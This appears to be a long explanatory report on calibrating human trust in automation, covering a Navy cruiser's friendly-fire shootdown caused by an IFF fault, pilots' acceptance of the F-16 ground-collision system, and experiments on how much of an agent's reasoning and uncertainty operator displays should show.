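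People on the ship could control who knew about the fault. They did not report that evening's five failures to the strike group, although under the group's standing orders, every US ship was expected to have fully working IFF. Part of the reason may be the Navy's definition of a reportable "casualty", which Shukla quotes as a malfunction that the crew cannot correct within 48 hours. A fault that disappears after a reset would not qualify, however often it returns. People on the ship may also have come to see eleven faults a day as normal.

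As the jets were returning, the shift changed in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew tracks and engages targets. The incoming operators did not know about the IFF malfunction either, according to The Washington Times (2025). The outgoing watch had seen the IFF fail repeatedly and had reason to doubt it, but unless someone briefed the new watch, they would trust it as much as usual.

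Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators found people up and down the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This kind of overtrust is easy to overlook because the crew relied on the absence of a signal, as people rely on an alarm that stays quiet, rather than following a wrong recommendation. For the operators who had just come on shift, "overtrust" describes the mismatch well enough but doesn't explain it, since they could not have adjusted to a fault that nobody had told them about.

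If the strike group had known, it could have required Gettysburg to check with the carrier before firing at any contact that did not answer. Shukla argues for tighter procedures of this kind whenever IFF and datalinks are unreliable. Instead, the group used "command by negation", in which subordinate commanders act on their own judgment unless a superior stops them. This resembles management by exception, with a person in place of the machine. It depends on the superior knowing enough to object in time.

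### How much a missing reply means

A calculation shows how much the fault matters. Suppose 20 percent of contacts are hostile, hostile contacts never answer IFF, and friendly aircraft answer 98 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 contacts, all 200 hostile ones and 16 of the 800 friendly aircraft are silent. The probability that a silent contact is hostile is therefore 200/216, or about 93 percent.

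Now suppose a fault means that only 50 percent of friendly replies reach the screen. There are still 200 silent enemies, but now there are also 400 silent friends, and the probability falls to 200/600, or 33 percent. The operator sees the same thing on the screen in both cases. In general, by Bayes' rule,

P(hostile | silent) = h / (h + (1 − h) · s)

where h is the share of contacts that are hostile and s is the chance that a friend appears silent. The screen gives the operator neither number. To interpret a missing reply, the operator needs to know how reliable the IFF is at that moment.

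These figures are illustrative, but a 20 percent share of hostile contacts is not absurd for that night. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* quotes an official as saying the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones around that time. Those four hostile contacts would be 20 percent of the total if there were also sixteen friendly ones.

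The operator does not have to be sure of a fault to doubt that a silent contact is hostile. If there is an even chance of a fault, s is 26 percent, the average of 2 and 50 percent, and the probability that a silent contact is hostile is 49 percent. Five failures in five hours would have justified about that much doubt.

A fault in the ship's own equipment can hide the replies of two friendly jets at once, so a second silent jet is weaker evidence of an attack than it would be if transponders failed independently. With independent failures, the chance of two friendly jets both being silent would be 1 in 2,500. The crew also has some chance of finding a fault on the ship, unlike the Tornado's fault in 2003. Gettysburg's crew could have checked whether aircraft they had already identified, such as their own helicopter, were showing up correctly, although an intermittent fault might still have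 passed that test.

But knowing about the IFF fault might not have been enough to save the jets. A crew that believes all friendly aircraft have landed will think almost any contact is hostile. If h is 90 percent, a silent contact has a 95 percent probability of being hostile even when half of all friendly replies are missing. Someone might also have had to correct the crew's belief about who was still flying.

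At a 33 percent probability that the contact is hostile, whether to fire still depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that ignoring a real missile would kill ten people on average and that shooting down a friendly jet would kill two. Firing then leads to fewer expected deaths whenever the probability of a hostile contact is above one in six, so a crew with no time to check should still fire at 33 percent. Knowing about the fault helps mainly by giving the crew a strong reason to check if they can. The carrier's approach controllers were already in contact with the first jet, so a short radio call would probably have identified it.

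### Who the investigators held responsible

The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They judged it wrong given the "totality of information available" to him, including "multiple data points" indicating that the jets were friendly. The jets' speed and altitude were probably among these, since most anti-ship cruise missiles fly lower and faster than a jet coming in to land at 300 knots. The investigators accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. They also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. But they held that he could have understood and mitigated both the faulty equipment and his watch team's lack of proficiency.

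Whether this is fair depends on the standard. A captain who believed that his IFF worked and that all friendly aircraft had landed would have had good reason to fire at two silent contacts heading for his ship. The investigators judged the captain by what he could have known, which seems reasonable because a captain's job includes making sure that the people on watch know about faults. The same standard would be harsh for an operator who had just come on shift.

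They did not blame Hodges alone. According to Task & Purpose, they thought people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. That was a lot to expect in the roughly 40 seconds between the launches, although Gettysburg had announced the first engagement by radio. The slow response afterwards is harder to defend. At 23:25 UTC the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have overridden the cruiser, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

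Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he too had failed to assess the accumulated risk from the group's equipment and lack of proficiency. The Navy says it has held people accountable, but it has redacted the details. Hodges handed over command in January 2025. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him, but The Washington Times reports that he left after a standard two-year tour. SOFREP, a military news site, reports that officials called the handover routine. Given these conflicting reports, the change of command is not good evidence that the Navy punished him.

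### Repairs, and the incidents of 2026

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including the IFF problem, and started 15 training initiatives. Shukla writes that the shootdown also led to a sharp reduction in flying and more restrictive air defence procedures.

More reliable IFF makes a missing reply better evidence of an enemy, but it also gives crews more reason to rely on the system, so they could be even less prepared for a later fault. A partial remedy would be to display the share of known friendly aircraft whose IFF replies had reached the screen in the last few minutes, which estimates 1 − s. This would help only while the ship had another way to identify friendly aircraft, and on Gettysburg those other ways were failing too.

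Friendly fire has continued in the region. Gordon (2026) reports in *US Fighter Accidentally Shot Down F-16 Near Iran, Pentagon Says* that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters in March 2026, and that another American fighter shot down a US F-16 near Iran on 4 December. The military attributes the loss of the F-16 to "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that a full investigation was still under way two days after the shootdown, so it is too early to say whether an identification fault contributed.

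## The F-16's automatic ground collision system: how pilots came to trust it

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. Many pilots did not want a computer to take the controls at all, so the system's engineers faced the opposite problem from the Patriot and Gettysburg cases, where crews trusted their equipment too much.

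The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or cannot respond in time. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a target, or unconscious after a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics cited in *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA.

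### From terrain map to pull-up

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital terrain map. The computer projects the aircraft's path, builds a profile of the nearby terrain from the map, and compares the two. If a collision is imminent, the computer waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The pilot gets control back as soon as the danger has passed.

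The pilot does not have to do anything, but can override a recovery or switch the system off. Two chevrons on the head-up display, the glass panel in front of the pilot, move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of recovery and meet when the pull-up begins.

The engineers' first design priority was to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, their second was not to impede the mission, and their third was to avoid collisions. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, words part of the second priority as "It should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions."

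Preventing collisions ranks last among the system's priorities because pilots had switched off earlier ground warning systems that sounded too often. A system that prevented every collision while switched on, but annoyed pilots so much that they flew one sortie in five without it, would prevent about 80 percent of collisions, fewer than a system that prevented 98 percent and stayed on.

### The 1.5-second margin

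An early recovery leaves room for errors in the map and the sensors, while a late one may fail. But an early recovery interrupts pilots who are flying low on purpose and are about to pull up themselves. To find out how late a recovery had to be to avoid this, the developers ran flight tests in 1997. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

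The tests showed that a recovery feels like a nuisance if it begins more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which an aggressive pull-up would still clear the ground. Earlier work had defined nuisances by height. A simple calculation shows why time works better. For an aircraft diving at speed v and angle γ towards flat ground, the height at which a recovery stops being a nuisance is roughly

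h = (v²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)] + 1.5 · v · sin γ

where g is the acceleration of gravity and n is 5 for a 5 g pull-up. The first term is the height lost in the pull-up, and the second is the height lost in the 1.5 seconds before it. (The formula assumes constant speed and leaves out the time needed to roll and build up g.) At 450 knots, h is about 350 metres in a 30-degree dive and about 80 metres in a 10-degree dive. A system that always acted at 350 metres would interrupt pilots in shallow dives long before they thought it necessary. If it always acted at 80 metres, it would be too late in the steeper dive, where the pull-up alone takes about 180 metres.

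The same margin explains why the developers gave up on warnings. Earlier research found that even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. A useful warning must therefore come at least half a second before the pilot would consider it timely, and Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a warning system free of nuisances. That seems a little too strong, since pilots may tolerate a sound that comes half a second early more readily than a computer that takes the controls that early. But no warning helps a pilot who has passed out, and a Pentagon study in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground warning systems.

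Waiting also improves the prediction, because the aircraft has less time to change course before it would hit the ground. Similarly, if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado. Auto-GCAS can wait until almost the last moment because engineers can calculate how long a pull-up takes and nobody has to approve the maneuver.

This approach reduces the conflict between avoiding nuisances and avoiding late rescues, but does not remove it. The 1.5 seconds must cover all the errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the model of the recovery. If those errors add up to more than 1.5 seconds, the designers must accept either some nuisances or some failed rescues.

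### What pilots and engineers reported

*Distrust of Automation* (ASASI, 2021), a presentation to air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from the pilot community. Test pilots' change of mind is the best documented. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues used questionnaires, interviews and observation to study 15 test pilots, who had all flown with Auto-GCAS and had worked with it for a median of 2.5 years.

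Eleven of these pilots marked their trust in the system against its capability on a graph, first as they remembered it from the beginning and then as it stood at the time. A diagonal line represented perfectly calibrated trust. The pilots tended to start well below the line and finish slightly below it. Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers, interviewed 12 of them, and found the same pattern. Both groups called this remaining doubt healthy scepticism. However, the participants judged the system's capability as well as their own trust, so the graphs show only that they believed their trust was well calibrated.

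In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) report the test pilots' reasons for trusting the system, apparently from the same 15 people. The most important was that the system avoided false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work reliably in tests, and the chevrons helped them anticipate its actions. The manoeuvre was familiar too, since pilots learn to do the same wings-level pull-up themselves.

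Test pilots had unusually good opportunities to learn. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, one test programme included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, or about 11 an hour. Most of the test pilots said they would be comfortable with level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. But these pilots had helped to develop the system, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have made their answers too positive.

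Operational pilots see far less of the system at work. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* analyses a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots. Those who found the system easier to use also tended to find it more useful, though the relationship was only moderate. Only about 12 percent of the pilots surveyed had experienced an activation. For the others, each low flight without an interruption was evidence that the system would not interfere, but their flights gave them no evidence that it would save them.

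Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study, described in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. According to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the Air Force planned the four-year study to record how trust developed, as well as pilots' concerns and experiences. Following pilots over time is a better way to study calibration than asking them once, because pilots who heard about failures or nuisances after the first year might change their minds.

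### Rumours and videos

Pilots without much direct experience of Auto-GCAS depend on what they hear from others, and some of what they heard was wrong. Koltai and colleagues came across gossip that the system did not work, based on the crash of an aircraft that did not have it. Some pilots thought they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had used a different system. The military's many acronyms and the system's changing designs over 30 years of development probably contributed to the confusion.

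Professional pride was another obstacle. The researchers heard the saying that controlled flight into terrain "weeds out the weak", and a number of test pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but that they didn't need it themselves. Its supporters therefore promoted it as a way to improve combat ability as well as safety. Test pilots also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did.

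After 2014, people could point to real rescues. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system first saved a pilot in a steep strafing attack and saved a second within four months of entering service. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) drew attention to a cockpit video of the fourth confirmed save. *Fruits of Labor*, also in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes another case, in which an allied pilot lost consciousness on a training flight and later met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system.

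Field research has found that videos of saves raise pilots' trust. This seems reasonable, because a head-up display recording shows the dive, the ground and the recovery, so pilots can judge whether the aircraft would have crashed. But a collection of saves doesn't show how often the system fails. It could easily produce overtrust in pilots with little experience of the system, so they should also see recordings of its failures and hear about its limits.

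### Saves, and crashes it did not prevent

The published count of saves has risen slowly. AFRL at one point credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives the highest count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, which is one save more than AFRL's later count. The head of its Israeli branch repeated those figures in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

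In most of these saves, the system probably did prevent a crash, because it acts later than a pilot normally would. This is less certain when the pilot was conscious or about to wake up. In one save that Lockheed Martin describes, a student pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and added to the pull-up himself. He might have woken in time without the system.

AFRL says the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Koltai and colleagues describe the figure as a design goal based on historical accidents, so it is not a success rate in service. Calculating that rate would require both the number of saves and the number of F-16s that have flown into the ground with a working Auto-GCAS. Neither AFRL nor Lockheed Martin gives the second number with its count of saves.

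The system also does not prevent crashes with many other causes. For example, an automatic pull-up cannot keep an aircraft in the air if the aircraft no longer has the power to fly. An F-16 crashed in South Korea in 2023 after partly losing power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). Another crashed in Michigan in September 2026 after a possible bird strike (Greet, 2026, *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting*).

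### Flying lower because the system is there

A pilot who believes Auto-GCAS will always save him may fly more aggressively. Three of the 15 test pilots said having it would change the way they flew, and one said he was already more comfortable flying lower. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

The test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons made this worse. Some valued them because they gave pilots a chance to pull up before the system did. Others worried that pilots would use them to judge how close to the ground they could go. Pilots who tested the system during development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use mostly wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to compare how low pilots fly with and without them. The chevrons are reported to build trust, but until someone makes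 that comparison, they also remain a plausible cause of overtrust.

Pilots would have to take risks much more often to cancel out the benefit. If the system really prevents 98 percent of collisions, they would have to get into 50 times as many potential collisions for deaths to reach the number expected without it. If it prevents only 80 percent, five times as many would be enough. The percentage prevented could also fall as pilots flew lower, since the lowest flights leave the least room for errors in the map.

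### How far the success transfers

Other aircraft are now getting similar systems. Auto-GCAS came to the F-35 in 2019. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports successful tests of an automatic recovery system on older F/A-18 Hornets, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that newer ones will get Auto-GCAS itself. The Navy said in its 2026 budget request that such a system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The design should carry over fairly well. According to Niedober and colleagues, the 1.5-second criterion applies to all aircraft, and engineers only have to recalculate the pull-up for each type.

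A related system for avoiding collisions between aircraft poses a harder problem, because pilots never want to hit the ground but sometimes fly close to other aircraft on purpose. The computer has to distinguish this from an impending collision. In interviews with 166 F-16 and F-22 pilots, a common concern was that the system would interfere with intentional close flying, for example in practice dogfights or when inspecting a damaged jet.

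Automated weapons operate in conditions much less favorable to trust than Auto-GCAS does. Auto-GCAS has one narrow goal, which the pilot shares. When it succeeds, the pilot usually knows within seconds, while a Patriot crew that fires at a friendly aircraft may believe for some time that it has destroyed a missile. An unnecessary pull-up usually just annoys the pilot, but a mistaken launch can kill someone. Auto-GCAS also does not have to identify targets that may be disguised, although an enemy who deceived the aircraft's satellite navigation might be able to make the computer use the wrong part of the map.

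The developers' use of pilot feedback is easier to transfer. Years before Auto-GCAS entered service, they measured what pilots would tolerate and how quickly they could react, and built those limits into the design. The system does not estimate the pilot's trust or workload in flight. Developers of an air defence system could likewise measure how long a crew needs to judge a doubtful track and compare that with the time an engagement allows. If the crew needs longer than it has, the designers would have to give the crew more time or restrict what the system may fire at.

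## Showing operators an agent's plans, reasons and uncertainty

The chevrons in an F-16 show the pilot when Auto-GCAS is about to pull up. They don't show why, but the pilot already knows, because Auto-GCAS only pulls up to avoid hitting the ground. When software plans a route or divides work among several drones, there may be many reasons for its plan, and some of them may be wrong or out of date. An operator who has to approve the plan needs to see those reasons as well as the timing.

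An agent is software or a robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. For more than a decade, researchers linked to the US Army have studied how much of an agent's planning an interface should show.

### The SAT model

The US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out the SAT model, which underlies much of this work. The model draws on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means, and project what will happen next.

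SAT sorts what an agent can display into three matching levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, the chance of success, and the uncertainty in those forecasts.

Suppose an uncrewed truck is carrying water to an outpost, and the agent recommends leaving the main road for a track to the east.

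| Level | What the display shows | An error the operator could catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Going to the northern outpost; turn onto the eastern track at the next junction | The water is for the southern outpost |
| 2 | Reported bomb at the bridge on the main road; the track is wide enough for the truck | Engineers cleared the bomb an hour ago |
| 3 | Arrival at 14:40, with an 80 percent chance of arriving by 15:00; uncertain because the latest image of the track is two days old | Heavy rain has flooded the track since then |

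In each case the operator has information that the agent lacks. Without level 2, an operator who had heard that the bomb was cleared would see only an unexplained detour and might assume the agent had detected some other danger.

In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one before, but an interface can show the SAT levels separately. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, which for the truck would be the track and the arrival time.

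They expect greater transparency to lower people's trust in an agent if it is unreliable. The aim is for operators to accept more of the agent's correct recommendations and reject more of its wrong ones. They also list an outcome in which the operator rightly rejects a bad plan but replaces it with another bad one. An explanation can expose a fault in the agent's plan without helping the operator find a better one.

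Chen and colleagues expected transparency to raise workload, because operators have more to read. Level 3 information might offset some of the increase by sparing operators calculations they would otherwise do themselves.

### Choosing plans for several vehicles

IMPACT was a Defense Department project in which one operator directed several uncrewed vehicles of different kinds. The operator chose "plays", templates for tasks such as scouting a road with a certain number of aircraft and ground vehicles. An agent recommended which play to use and how to carry it out.

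*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested a simulated version of this agent on college students. For each mission, the agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative. Each student completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels, including uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, so a student who always chose it would have been right 62.5 percent of the time.

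Performance improved with each increase in transparency. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this and related research, students with the full display were best at following the agent when it was right and rejecting its advice when it was wrong. If the display had only made them more likely to agree with the agent, they would have rejected less of its wrong advice. Response time and workload did not increase.

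Trust also rose, but the agent was wrong equally often in all three conditions, so higher trust alone does not show better calibration. The students' choices are better evidence of improved calibration.

This experiment added projections and uncertainty together, so it could not show which of them helped. A follow-up, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), separated them. One display showed levels 1 and 2, a second added projections, and a third added projections and uncertainty. The third again produced the best performance without raising workload, but this time people took significantly longer to respond as transparency increased. The designers had also changed the layout. The earlier display used text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map, while the new one put most of the information in a panel below the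 map, with text and sliding bars. The extra time could have come from the added information, the layout, or both.

The effect of showing uncertainty on trust is less clear. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports that trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the interface also showed uncertainty. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing uncertainty may reduce both trust and usability. Lower trust would be appropriate if the agent was unsure, but the loss of usability is more worrying because people may stop using a display they dislike, as pilots did with the early ground warning systems.

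In another Army programme, people monitored a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They predicted its future state better, and trusted it more, when the display included projections. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit. Perhaps the result differed from IMPACT's because a large uncertainty can change which plan an IMPACT operator chooses, whereas the people monitoring the mule only had to follow what it was doing.

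These results also depend on how well the displayed uncertainty matches the agent's real chance of being wrong. An experimenter can make a simulated agent display suitable uncertainty, but a real agent that never received an order cannot display uncertainty about it, and may show high confidence when it is wrong.

### The convoy experiments

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether showing operators an agent's reasons makes them less complacent. It reports two experiments with 60 people each, recruited from a Florida university and the surrounding community. Their average age was 21.

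Each participant supervised a convoy consisting of their own vehicle, a drone and a ground robot, on three missions of about half an hour. Six times per mission, an agent called RoboLeader recommended leaving the planned route because of a possible hazard. It was right in 12 of the 18 cases. In the other six, messages from command gave participants the information they needed to reject the advice. Meanwhile, participants had to spot threats on camera feeds and answer questions from command.

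Groups of 20 each used one of three displays. The first showed only the agent's recommendation. The second added the reason, such as a potential roadside bomb, and the third also gave the age of the report behind that reason, such as one hour. In the first experiment, participants saw hazards only on the planned route and had been told that the alternative was at least as safe. In the second, they saw hazards on both routes, and the agent's reasons listed several hazards, each weighted high, medium or low.

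| Experiment and display | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | Decision time | Trust (12–84) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: recommendation only | 93% | 54% | 1.4 | 7.6 s | 58.6 |
| 1: with reason | 91% | 19% | 2.2 | 7.5 s | 54.4 |
| 1: with reason and age | 94% | 44% | 1.7 | 8.1 s | 61.6 |
| 2: recommendation only | 69% | 17% | 1.5 | 10.9 s | 51.0 |
| 2: with reasons | 68% | 15% | 1.5 | 12.5 s | 51.8 |
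| 2: with reasons and age | 74% | 25% | 1.3 | 12.5 s | 52.0 |

The column headed d′ is a measure from signal detection theory of how well people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, regardless of how willing they are to accept recommendations in general:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of right recommendations that operators accept, F is the share of wrong ones they accept, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A value of zero means operators cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The values in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the group averages that Wright and colleagues report.

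In the first experiment, people who saw only the recommendations accepted more than half of the wrong ones, and six of the 20 accepted all of the wrong ones. People who also saw a reason accepted 19 percent of the wrong recommendations and almost as many right ones as the first group. When the age of the report was added, acceptance of wrong recommendations rose to 44 percent. Trust was lowest in the group that made the best decisions. Reported workload and overall decision times did not differ significantly between the groups.

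The reason probably helped because participants could compare it with the messages from command. If the agent gives a bomb as its reason but command has reported the area clear, the conflict is easy to see. Wright and colleagues think the age of the report was ambiguous. Participants had no rule for deciding whether a four-hour-old report was still valid, so they may have deferred to the agent.

Wright and colleagues also suggest that the extra detail overwhelmed people. That seems less convincing, because the group that saw the report's age rated its workload slightly lower than the group that saw only the reason. It also did better on questions about its surroundings and what would happen next. These participants may have watched their surroundings more and checked the route less. Perhaps the precise time also made the agent look more credible, which would fit their higher trust.

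In the second experiment the three displays made no significant difference to wrong acceptances, workload or trust. Even without reasons, people accepted only 17 percent of the wrong recommendations, but they also turned down 31 percent of the right ones, compared with 7 percent in the first experiment, and d′ hardly changed. They had mostly become more reluctant to accept any recommendation, so the low rate of wrong acceptances doesn't show that seeing both routes cured the complacency. Wright and colleagues similarly say that information about both routes gave people more reasons to reject than to accept.

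People who saw reasons made about 13 correct decisions out of 18 in the second experiment, compared with nearly 16 in the first. Accepting everything would have scored 12. Both the map and the explanations had become more complicated, so the comparison can't show which change lowered the scores.

When the display in the second experiment included reasons, people who scored low on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation rejected more wrong recommendations than high scorers did. Without reasons, the two groups did about equally well.

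The harm from showing a report's age is not well established, because each group had only 20 people and they differed widely. The effect was significant in the first experiment but not in the second, although it was in the same direction. The simulation also paused while participants decided, so the experiments do not show what happens when a convoy keeps moving while its operator reads.

### Why more information is not always better

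An added item helps the operator decide only if it is more likely to appear with a right recommendation than with a wrong one, or the other way round. Suppose an agent is right two-thirds of the time. Its stated reason conflicts with a message from command in 90 percent of the cases where it is wrong, but in only 5 percent of those where it is right. When the operator sees such a conflict, the probability that the recommendation is right falls to

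(2/3 × 0.05) / (2/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.90) = 10 percent

If right and wrong recommendations are equally likely to rest on a one-hour-old report, seeing the report's age leaves the probability that the recommendation is right at 67 percent. The operator has spent time reading the age without learning anything about whether to accept. In practice, a report's age could be very informative, for instance if hazards usually disappear within two hours, but only to an operator who knows that they do.

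This may partly explain why IMPACT and the convoy experiments had different results. Projections of how each plan would turn out are directly relevant to choosing between plans, while the age of a report is only indirectly relevant, and nobody had explained how. The programmes also differed in their tasks and displays, which could also explain the results. Akash and colleagues cite an argument that transparency can reduce trust when people cannot interpret the information or act on it.

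How much a delay matters depends on the situation. In the second convoy experiment, people took about 1.7 seconds longer when the display included reasons, although the difference was not quite significant. That hardly matters for a supply convoy, but if the Patriot crew in 2003 had less than ten seconds, the same delay would have taken up at least a sixth of their time. The 2018 review describes a study by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly. It also slowed their decisions and increased their workload, neither of which happened in the first IMPACT experiment.

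Transparency may also help less when an agent acts on its own. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant automation. In the first two, transparency helped people work with automation of individual components. The third used automation that carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not reappear. The agents in IMPACT and the convoy experiments made a recommendation and waited for an answer, so the same displays may not help someone supervising an agent that acts without waiting.

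One fixed display is therefore unlikely to suit every operator and situation, which is a reason to adjust transparency during the task, as Akash and colleagues do.

### Two-way transparency

In IMPACT, the agent's mistakes came from outside information, such as the commander's intent. A good display can help the operator notice that a plan conflicts with that intent, but it does not correct the agent, which may make the same mistake on the next mission.

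*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* proposes that information should flow both ways. The operator would see the agent's plans and reasons, and the agent would receive the operator's goals and corrections. Each would also need to know which tasks belong to the person, the machine, or both. For example, if an agent planned around three constraints, an operator who had read a recent intelligence report could tell it to ignore one. The agent would then make a new plan, so the operator would not have to.

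Parts of two-way transparency already existed when the review appeared. The IMPACT interface for trained military personnel let operators change the constraints on a plan and ask for more of the agent's rationale. The robotic mule's display showed what the robot had inferred about the squad's actions, so soldiers could see if it had misread them. For the student version of IMPACT, the review suggested a chat box, which would require either extensive operator training or an agent that understood ordinary language well. Language models have since made the second option much more practical. The review reported no test of whether two-way transparency improves a team's performance and called this an open question.

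Two-way transparency can also introduce new errors. An operator may give the agent a mistaken correction, or the agent may misinterpret a correct one. A sensible precaution is for the agent to display its interpretation before acting, much as pilots read instructions back to air traffic control. This step adds a message to each exchange.

Even on a poor link, an agent can send all three SAT levels quickly in words, but the evidence behind them takes much longer to send. A recommendation with a short reason, like those in the first convoy experiment, is about 60 characters, or 480 bits. On a link that carries 2,400 bits per second, it would take 0.2 seconds to send, while a 100-kilobyte photograph of the hazard would take about five and a half minutes.

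Delays and interruptions disrupt two-way exchanges more than one-way messages, because the operator and agent have to wait for each other's replies. If each message takes ten seconds to arrive, exchanging a recommendation, a correction, a revised plan and an approval takes at least 40 seconds. If the link fails after the correction, the operator may not know whether the agent received it.

Armed forces have long had a similar problem with human subordinates who lose contact. One answer is mission command, in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and leave subordinates to decide how. When no further orders arrive, subordinates can rely on the commander's intent, which Australian doctrine, quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, defines as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". Hepworth and colleagues want to extend mission command to robots,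 but judge that machines can meet several of its principles only in some contexts.

For an agent, this would mean receiving the operator's goals and limits before the mission, while the link is still good. The agent would then need fewer corrections, but if the commander's priorities changed after the link failed, it would keep pursuing the old ones. The operator would therefore also have to decide in advance what the agent must not do without fresh approval.

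If bandwidth were limited, a designer would probably have the agent send its proposed action and main reason first, and pictures only on request. The operator would then often have the agent's reasons without the evidence for them, and could catch only errors that conflicted with what she already knew.

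## A reconnaissance robot that adjusts its explanations to estimated trust and workload

In the IMPACT and convoy experiments, the display stayed the same throughout each set of missions. Akash and colleagues, engineers at Purdue University, built a simulated robot that could change its display between recommendations, based on a running estimate of the operator's trust and workload. They fitted a model of the operator, used it to design a feedback controller, and tested the controller on new people.

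### The search task

Each participant played three missions on a computer. In each mission they searched 15 buildings as quickly as they could, and each building had an even chance of containing gunmen. Before entering each building, they chose between light armour, in which a search took 3 seconds, and heavy armour, in which it took about 7. Heavy armour gave complete protection, but a participant who wore light armour and met gunmen had to wait another 20 seconds to recover.

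A robot surveyed each building first and recommended a type of armour. It was right 70 percent of the time, and it missed gunmen as often as it raised false alarms. Participants did not know its failure rate.

The robot had three displays. At low transparency it reported only whether it had found gunmen and which armour to wear. At medium transparency it also showed a bar with its danger reading relative to a threshold. At high transparency it added seven thermal images from inside the building, so participants could look for gunmen themselves.

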